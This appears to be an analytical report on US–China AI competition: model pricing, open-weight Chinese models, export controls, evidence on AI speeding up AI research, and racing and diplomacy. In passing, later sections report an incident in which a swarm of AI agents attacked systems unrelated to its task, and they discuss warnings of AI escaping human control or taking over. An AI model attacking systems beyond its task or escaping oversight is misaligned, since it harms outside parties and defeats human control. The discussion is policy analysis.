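| Qwen3.8-Max | $6.00 | Zhang |
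| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | Liu |

Nobody could sell copper at eight times a competitor's price, but Anthropic charged more than eight times as much for Fable 5 as Alibaba did for Qwen3.8-Max. One reason is that a token is a unit of text rather than a unit of useful work. If a user repeats a task until the model gets it right, and each attempt has the same chance of success, then:

average cost of a finished task = (price of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ chance of success

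Suppose each attempt at a difficult task uses a million output tokens, and the cheaper model, Qwen3.8-Max, succeeds 45% of the time while Fable 5 succeeds 90% of the time. If checking is free, a finished task costs about $13 with Qwen and $56 with Fable. If an engineer spends $100 worth of time checking each attempt, the cost rises to about $236 with Qwen and $167 with Fable. The more expensive model is worth paying for when tasks are hard and mistakes are costly to find, but the cheaper one is better value on easy tasks, where both nearly always succeed.

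Customers' choices fit this explanation. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens in the month to August were Chinese, Liu reports. But Chinese models had the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories. OpenRouter's figures probably overstate China's share of total use, because the service attracts people who like to compare models, while large companies often buy directly from developers.

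Users can change models easily, which should help Chinese developers, but it helps whoever has the best model as well as whoever has the cheapest. A video creator in Chengdu told Liu that he switched to OpenAI's coding tool when Anthropic, which does not offer its services in China, blocked his account, though he still thought Claude was better at complex coding.

### What American revenue shows

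Anthropic's revenue grew by 1,127% in a year to $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and most of it came from customers who pay by the token, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Alibaba's AI products and Baidu's AI business together brought in 22.6 billion yuan, or about $3.3 billion, in the first quarter, by Xinhua's figures. The comparison covers different quarters and the Chinese figures include some cloud services, but the gap is large. Customers kept paying higher prices for American models after cheaper Chinese models had come out.

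Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still puts growth at about 45% over the three months, and attributes the slowdown to competition from OpenAI and others and to customers' dislike of some new Claude models. One quarter isn't enough to determine whether Chinese prices will matter later, particularly since the American price cuts came partway through it.

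High revenue has not yet brought steady profits. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company had bought $5 billion of computing power on short-term contracts, which cost more than long-term ones. The research firm Sacra calculates that revenue fell from 2.08 times computing costs to 1.72 times. Those costs include research as well as serving customers, so the ratio is not a profit margin.

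Levitz may therefore prove right about low profits, but for a different reason. So far the money seems to be going to the owners of scarce chips and data centres rather than being lost to Chinese competition. A price collapse would still be dangerous. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can afford that only if revenue keeps growing very quickly.

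American developers can nevertheless survive a price war longer than Western solar firms could. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. That is more than all three phases of China's national chip fund combined. Solar firms such as Meyer Burger had no such reserve.

### Why do Chinese companies publish their models?

Many Chinese developers let anyone download their best models, partly because they are short of chips. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that limited access to chips makes it hard for a Chinese company to serve its users while also training its next model. People who download the weights run the model on their own chips rather than the company's.

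Publishing a model also brings attention, and DeepSeek's success showed other start-ups that an open release could help them attract investment and talent. Alibaba has an additional motive because programmers who get used to its Qwen models may later rent its cloud servers. Qwen had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to Hugging Face figures in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026).

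It is less clear that these downloads will give China the lasting position it has in batteries. In *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, Wu (2026), a venture capital investor, points out that the manufacturing supply chain stayed in China, so Chinese firms kept what they learned as they produced more. But when a European company adapts a Qwen model to its own data, much of the learning stays with that company. Wu thinks this is where the comparison with manufacturing fails.

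Publishing weights looks more like a commercial choice that Beijing approves of than a policy it imposed. Webster argues that the government could stop companies from releasing models, so it evidently did not consider the risk of recent releases unacceptable. It also has reasons to like these releases, which spread Chinese technology and undercut the expensive products of companies whose government is trying to hold China back. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", but he also asked for AI to stay secure and controllable. The words about openness go back to China's 2017 AI plan, before the first large language models. Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control.

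Webster doubts that fear of political dissent will lead Beijing to restrict open models. The government already watches the internet closely, and the strongest models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. He thinks Beijing would be more likely to act if open models became able to attack Chinese computer systems.

### Signs that China may close its best models

Chinese officials have begun to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced AI models, both open and closed. The commerce ministry held meetings about this in mid-2026 with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Officials also talked about treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and limiting who can fund start-ups. In April Beijing had ordered Meta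 to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders.

The talks did not stop the next releases. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights in late July, and a week later Alibaba promised to do the same for Qwen3.8-Max. The Straits Times' sources said that limits were not certain and, if imposed, might apply only to future models.

Companies have commercial reasons to become less open too. Alibaba and ByteDance already keep some of their models closed. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets smaller users run the model themselves but restricts large cloud companies that want to sell access to it. Otherwise, a large cloud company could take many of Moonshot AI's customers without having paid to develop the model. According to Zhou, at least one Chinese developer now thinks a frontier model should be priced like one. If more developers agree as their models improve, Chinese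 companies could release fewer cheap, open models even without an order from Beijing.

### Will foreign customers depend on Chinese AI?

Germany bought Chinese solar panels with little concern for security, since a basic panel only produces electricity. An AI model may read a company's private documents or write the software that runs its systems, so governments and large companies have more reason to worry about where it comes from. Some American experts want rules on the use of Chinese models.

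Open weights remove part of the problem. A bank that runs Qwen on its own servers doesn't send its data to Alibaba, and Beijing can't switch off a copy that the bank already has. But the model could still have hidden flaws, and the bank would depend on China for the next version. That dependence matters much more for a product that goes out of date in months than for a solar panel.

American suppliers can be unreliable too. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government later lifted the restrictions on Fable, but foreign customers had learned that Washington could cut them off without warning. The episode probably did more to attract them to Chinese open models than a small price cut would have.

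Foreign sales are therefore likely to vary much more between countries than sales of solar panels did. Businesses with small budgets and little confidential information have good reason to use Chinese models, while armed forces and many large Western companies will avoid them even if they are cheaper.

### Is overcapacity an advantage in robots and cars?

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in Arab News' *Overcapacity is China's biggest AI advantage* that surplus factories help China put AI into physical products. Local governments subsidize too many manufacturers, which then cut prices, so people buy more of the machines that AI can run on. More than 60% of the electric cars sold in China have driver-assistance features, often at no extra cost. These cars can record what their sensors detect and how their drivers react, which gives companies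 data for improving self-driving software.

Drones and industrial robots follow the same course. At least 45 local governments have announced industrial parks for drones. DJI, which makes 70% to 80% of the world's civilian drones, says its drones spray about a third of China's farmland. Chinese factories install about 280,000 industrial robots a year, roughly half the world total, and domestic companies supply nearly 60% of them.

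These figures support the first part of Zhang's argument, that overcapacity makes machines cheap and common. The claim that more machines lead to better AI is weaker. Waymo, which Chan ranks among the leaders in self-driving technology, reached that position with far fewer cars than Chinese manufacturers have on the road. Data quality and the computing power to learn from the data may matter more than the amount of data. The argument also applies much less to language models, which learn mainly from text and whose developers are short of chips.

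Humanoid robots will be a better test, because no country dominates the industry yet. In an interview with the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia, Hao Chen said they could "very plausibly" repeat the pattern of solar panels and electric cars once engineers solve the technical problems. He expects falling prices, overcapacity and a surge of exports that leads to trade disputes. The extent depends on how strongly Beijing promotes the industry. He expects any correction to come from a political decision by China's top leaders rather than from losses alone.

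Chen also argues that better American models might not prevent this. Tesla has some of the world's most advanced self-driving software, but it needed years of work on factories and suppliers before it could mass-produce competitive cars. Chinese robot makers already have the suppliers and much of the factory experience. They would still need a model that understands the physical world, but it would only have to be good enough for factory work.

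## Could AI that speeds up AI research make a lead last?

Chinese firms overtook solar and car companies that were improving slowly, but American AI developers are improving quickly and now use their own models to help build the next ones. If being ahead makes a developer improve faster, followers may stop catching up. Rhodium Group describes this process, called recursive self-improvement, as a spectrum. Laboratories have used AI for years to write code and make chips run more efficiently. At the far end of the spectrum, models would build their successors without people, which is not yet possible but may be close.

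### How a lead could feed itself

AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. In the argument for a lasting lead, the leading developers benefit most as models take over more of this work, because they have better models and more chips on which to run copies of them. They find improvements sooner, and their next models are better still at research. A follower goes through the same cycle with weaker models and fewer copies, so it falls further behind.

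The difference in ability can grow even if the lag in months does not. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. If a Chinese model is eight months behind, the leading model's horizon is 2^(8 ÷ 3.6), or about 4.7, times as long. If the doubling time halved and the lag stayed the same, it would be about 22 times as long.

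| Lag | Ratio if horizons double every 3.6 months | Ratio if they double every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 8 months | 4.7 | 22 |
| 12 months | 10 | 102 |

The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours. A model behind by a factor of 4.7 could handle tasks of nearly six hours, and one behind by a factor of 22 could handle tasks of just over an hour.

But the lag may change. In the simple lag model, a given compute gap produces a lag of fewer months when the leader speeds up. If progress became twice as fast for both countries, an eight-month lag would shrink to four, and the ratio would still be 4.7. The lead therefore widens only if Chinese developers don't speed up along with American ones. Contrary to the argument, the lag between released models seems to have shortened in 2026, although part of the American lead may be in unreleased models.

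### The evidence from Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

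The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence range 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

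METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Counting that extra research compute brings AI's share below half. This matters for export controls because it suggests that AI researchers are worth much more to a company that can keep adding chips.

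Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. The assessment is good evidence that AI speeds up research at one company, but not that the research can go on without people.

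Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR had judged it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the company's July models were already past an early-warning threshold.

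### The evidence from OpenAI

In November OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and its log-perplexity, or loss, is:

loss = −(average of ln p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next

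Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models on code from the company's own codebase. The loss, which is lower when predictions are better, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

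AI may not have caused this striking change. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Since GPT-5.2 was far more capable, most of the progress between them must have come from later stages of training, which the loss doesn't measure.

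Broader measures have not shown the same jump. METR researchers suggested in a note on 5 December that models differ in how well they use extra output, which could explain why the loss broke its trend while two capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four capability measures, but linked this to reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as others, and a new training method can produce a burst of progress without any self-improvement.

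All of this evidence comes from the leading American developers. It doesn't show whether DeepSeek or Alibaba is speeding up too, so it can't show that the American lead is growing.

### Experiments and harder ideas

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra takes this into account when estimating how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working for overall progress to double. If better software alone causes the doubling, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before, because the rest of the progress comes from growth in training compute, which has not sped up. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that multiple, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

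Self-improvement is seriously limited if a tenfold gain in labour only doubles progress, but that limit doesn't help a follower with few chips. By Tadepalli's formula, a follower with equal labour and a sixth of the compute improves its software at less than half the leader's speed. If AI did all the research, labour would also depend on chips. The follower would then have a sixth of both inputs and improve its software at a sixth of the leader's speed, even with an equally good model. Its overall progress would slow by less than that, because its stock of chips would still be growing. In the simple lag model, an eight-month lag would grow to about 21 months in two years if both countries' computing power grew equally fast and no ideas leaked.

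Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of capability also doubles the speed of research but makes the next doubling k times as much work. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 4 × k ÷ 2 months, and so on:

- If k = 1.5, the doublings take 4, 3, 2.25 months and so on. In theory an unlimited number would fit into 16 months, so something else, such as a shortage of chips, would have to stop the process.
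- If k = 2.5, they take 4, 5, 6.25 months and so on, and progress slows down even though AI does more of the work.

A small lead could become enormous in the first case, while in the second a follower would have time to catch up. Nobody has published evidence that settles the value of k. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. It is also unclear whether models can choose good research directions. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

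### Can a leader keep its advantage to itself?

Graylin, a technology executive who has spent 35 years working on American business in China, argues that securing software and know-how is almost impossible. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points to reports that unauthorised people gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and to the accidental leak of the source code for Anthropic's programming tool. Chinese developers have so far closed much of the gap through published research, distillation and their own work.

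AI that speeds up AI research could weaken the channels through which capability spreads. If a company uses its best model only for its own research, outsiders can't train their models on its answers. As AI makes more of the discoveries, fewer of them may reach rivals through papers or employees who change jobs. The company would lose sales, but it may accept that if the model speeds up its research enough.

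Theft would matter more than it does now, because a stolen copy of the leader's model would immediately give a Chinese developer an equally good AI researcher. The developer would still have far fewer chips, so it could run far fewer copies. Security at American laboratories and controls on chips are therefore complementary, since security protects the lead in model quality and chip controls protect the lead in the number of copies.

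### From better models to power

Even a large lead in models may not give a country power over its rival. Graylin rejects the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that lets one country dominate the others for good, and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Armed forces need to test and approve a model before they use it, and approval for the most sensitive American military uses can take more than a year. Graylin cites reports that planners of recent American operations in Iran used a 20-month-old version of Claude. If that is typical, a lead of eight months could disappear before the armed forces used the better model.

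A lead might still matter within weeks in cyberattacks, which need no factories and little new equipment. During an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. His concern is AI escaping human control, but a government could try to use the same abilities deliberately.

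Some analysts fear that superintelligent AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or by building a missile defence that nothing could get through. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and other scholars' view that spying would make any advantage brief. China's strength in manufacturing is another obstacle, since a country needs to build weapons and sensors as well as design them.

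In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also asks why Americans should expect to control an AI so powerful that factories, energy and alliances no longer matter, since the more powerful an AI is, the less safe it is to assume that the country that builds it will control it.

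### Could controls buy time for safety?

Amodei wants developers to slow down because he believes that AI is improving faster than people can learn to control it. He argues that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan includes evaluators inside AI companies, limits agreed between companies and democratic governments, and some coordination with China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He opposes a halt because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he wants Washington to keep its export controls while it negotiates. As Rhodium Group summarizes this camp's case, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too.

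As a rough calculation, suppose the United States is eight months ahead, and American developers halve their speed while Chinese developers keep theirs. China draws level after 16 months. The Americans make eight months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain eight months for safety work but use up their whole lead. In the simple lag model, strict chip controls would add about four months. That would bring the time gained to about a year, the low end of what Amodei wants, but would still use up the whole lead. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers also slowed down because they had fewer American advances to copy. Otherwise, a longer delay would require China's agreement.

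Anthropic has commercial interests on both sides of this question. Controls weaken its Chinese competitors, but its plan depends on automating its own research. According to Mowshowitz, its investor filing said it would lose to rivals if it failed to automate that research, and the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

Jensen Huang, who opposes tighter controls because he expects them to speed up Chinese self-reliance, sees self-improvement as another step in AI's normal development. Rhodium Group reports that Huang resigned from Nvidia in November at its board's request, but others in the technology industry share his view. If he is right about the pace of progress, the years of advantage gained from controls matter little more than any other years. Even controls that eventually backfire could be worthwhile if Amodei is right, because the important period would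 be over before China had built enough chip factories.

Beijing does not act as if a decisive moment were close. It has restricted purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, which would make little sense if it expected the next two years to settle the contest, unless it feared dependence on American suppliers more than it feared losing. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

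Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that artificial general intelligence would be only a first step toward a superintelligence that can improve itself. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that general intelligence was his company's goal and that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. His complaint supports the American view that the controls hurt Chinese companies. Because companies with this aim already exist, Beijing could take up the race quickly if it changed its mind.

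### The danger of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that trying to win could leave both countries worse off. The United States might lose a race it had helped to start. A race could also cause a war. AI capability is much harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so each side could misjudge the other's strength, and a government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, even if it was wrong. Finally, developers in a hurry have less time for safety, and a superintelligent system that escaped control would threaten both countries, whoever built it.

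Graylin compares the choice to a stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Two hunters who cooperate can catch a stag and eat for 30 days. Either can catch a hare alone and eat for 7 days, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Cooperating therefore yields more food on average if the other hunter is more than about 23% likely to do the same (7 ÷ 30).

That result depends on how bad it is to cooperate alone. If a country that slowed down while its rival raced lost the equivalent of 60 days of food, it would need to be about 74% sure that its rival would slow down too, since 30p − 60(1 − p) exceeds 7 only when p, the probability that the rival slows down, is above 0.74. Belief in a decisive lead therefore makes cooperation harder, even if the belief is false. Reliable ways to check what the other side is doing would make cooperation easier.

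### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have agreed to talk but have announced no limits on AI development. After Xi's state visit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel could help prevent the kind of misunderstanding that Rendall and colleagues fear, for example if an AI agent attacked a foreign network without its developer intending it.

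Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements released after the talks.

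Days before that meeting, Washington had announced its rule against renting large numbers of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Amodei sees no contradiction between such controls and talks on safety. Graylin thinks disputes over chips close diplomatic channels, and would limit controls to direct military threats and weapons of mass destruction. The meeting still went ahead and Beijing extended its truce on minerals, but the controls may have made a more detailed agreement less likely.

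An agreement on pace would also need a measure that both sides could check. Pachocki suggests that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Losses are also hard to compare between companies that split text into tokens differently or train on different data. A Chinese developer and an American one could report the same loss for models of very different ability, and neither government could verify the other side's figure without access to its laboratories.
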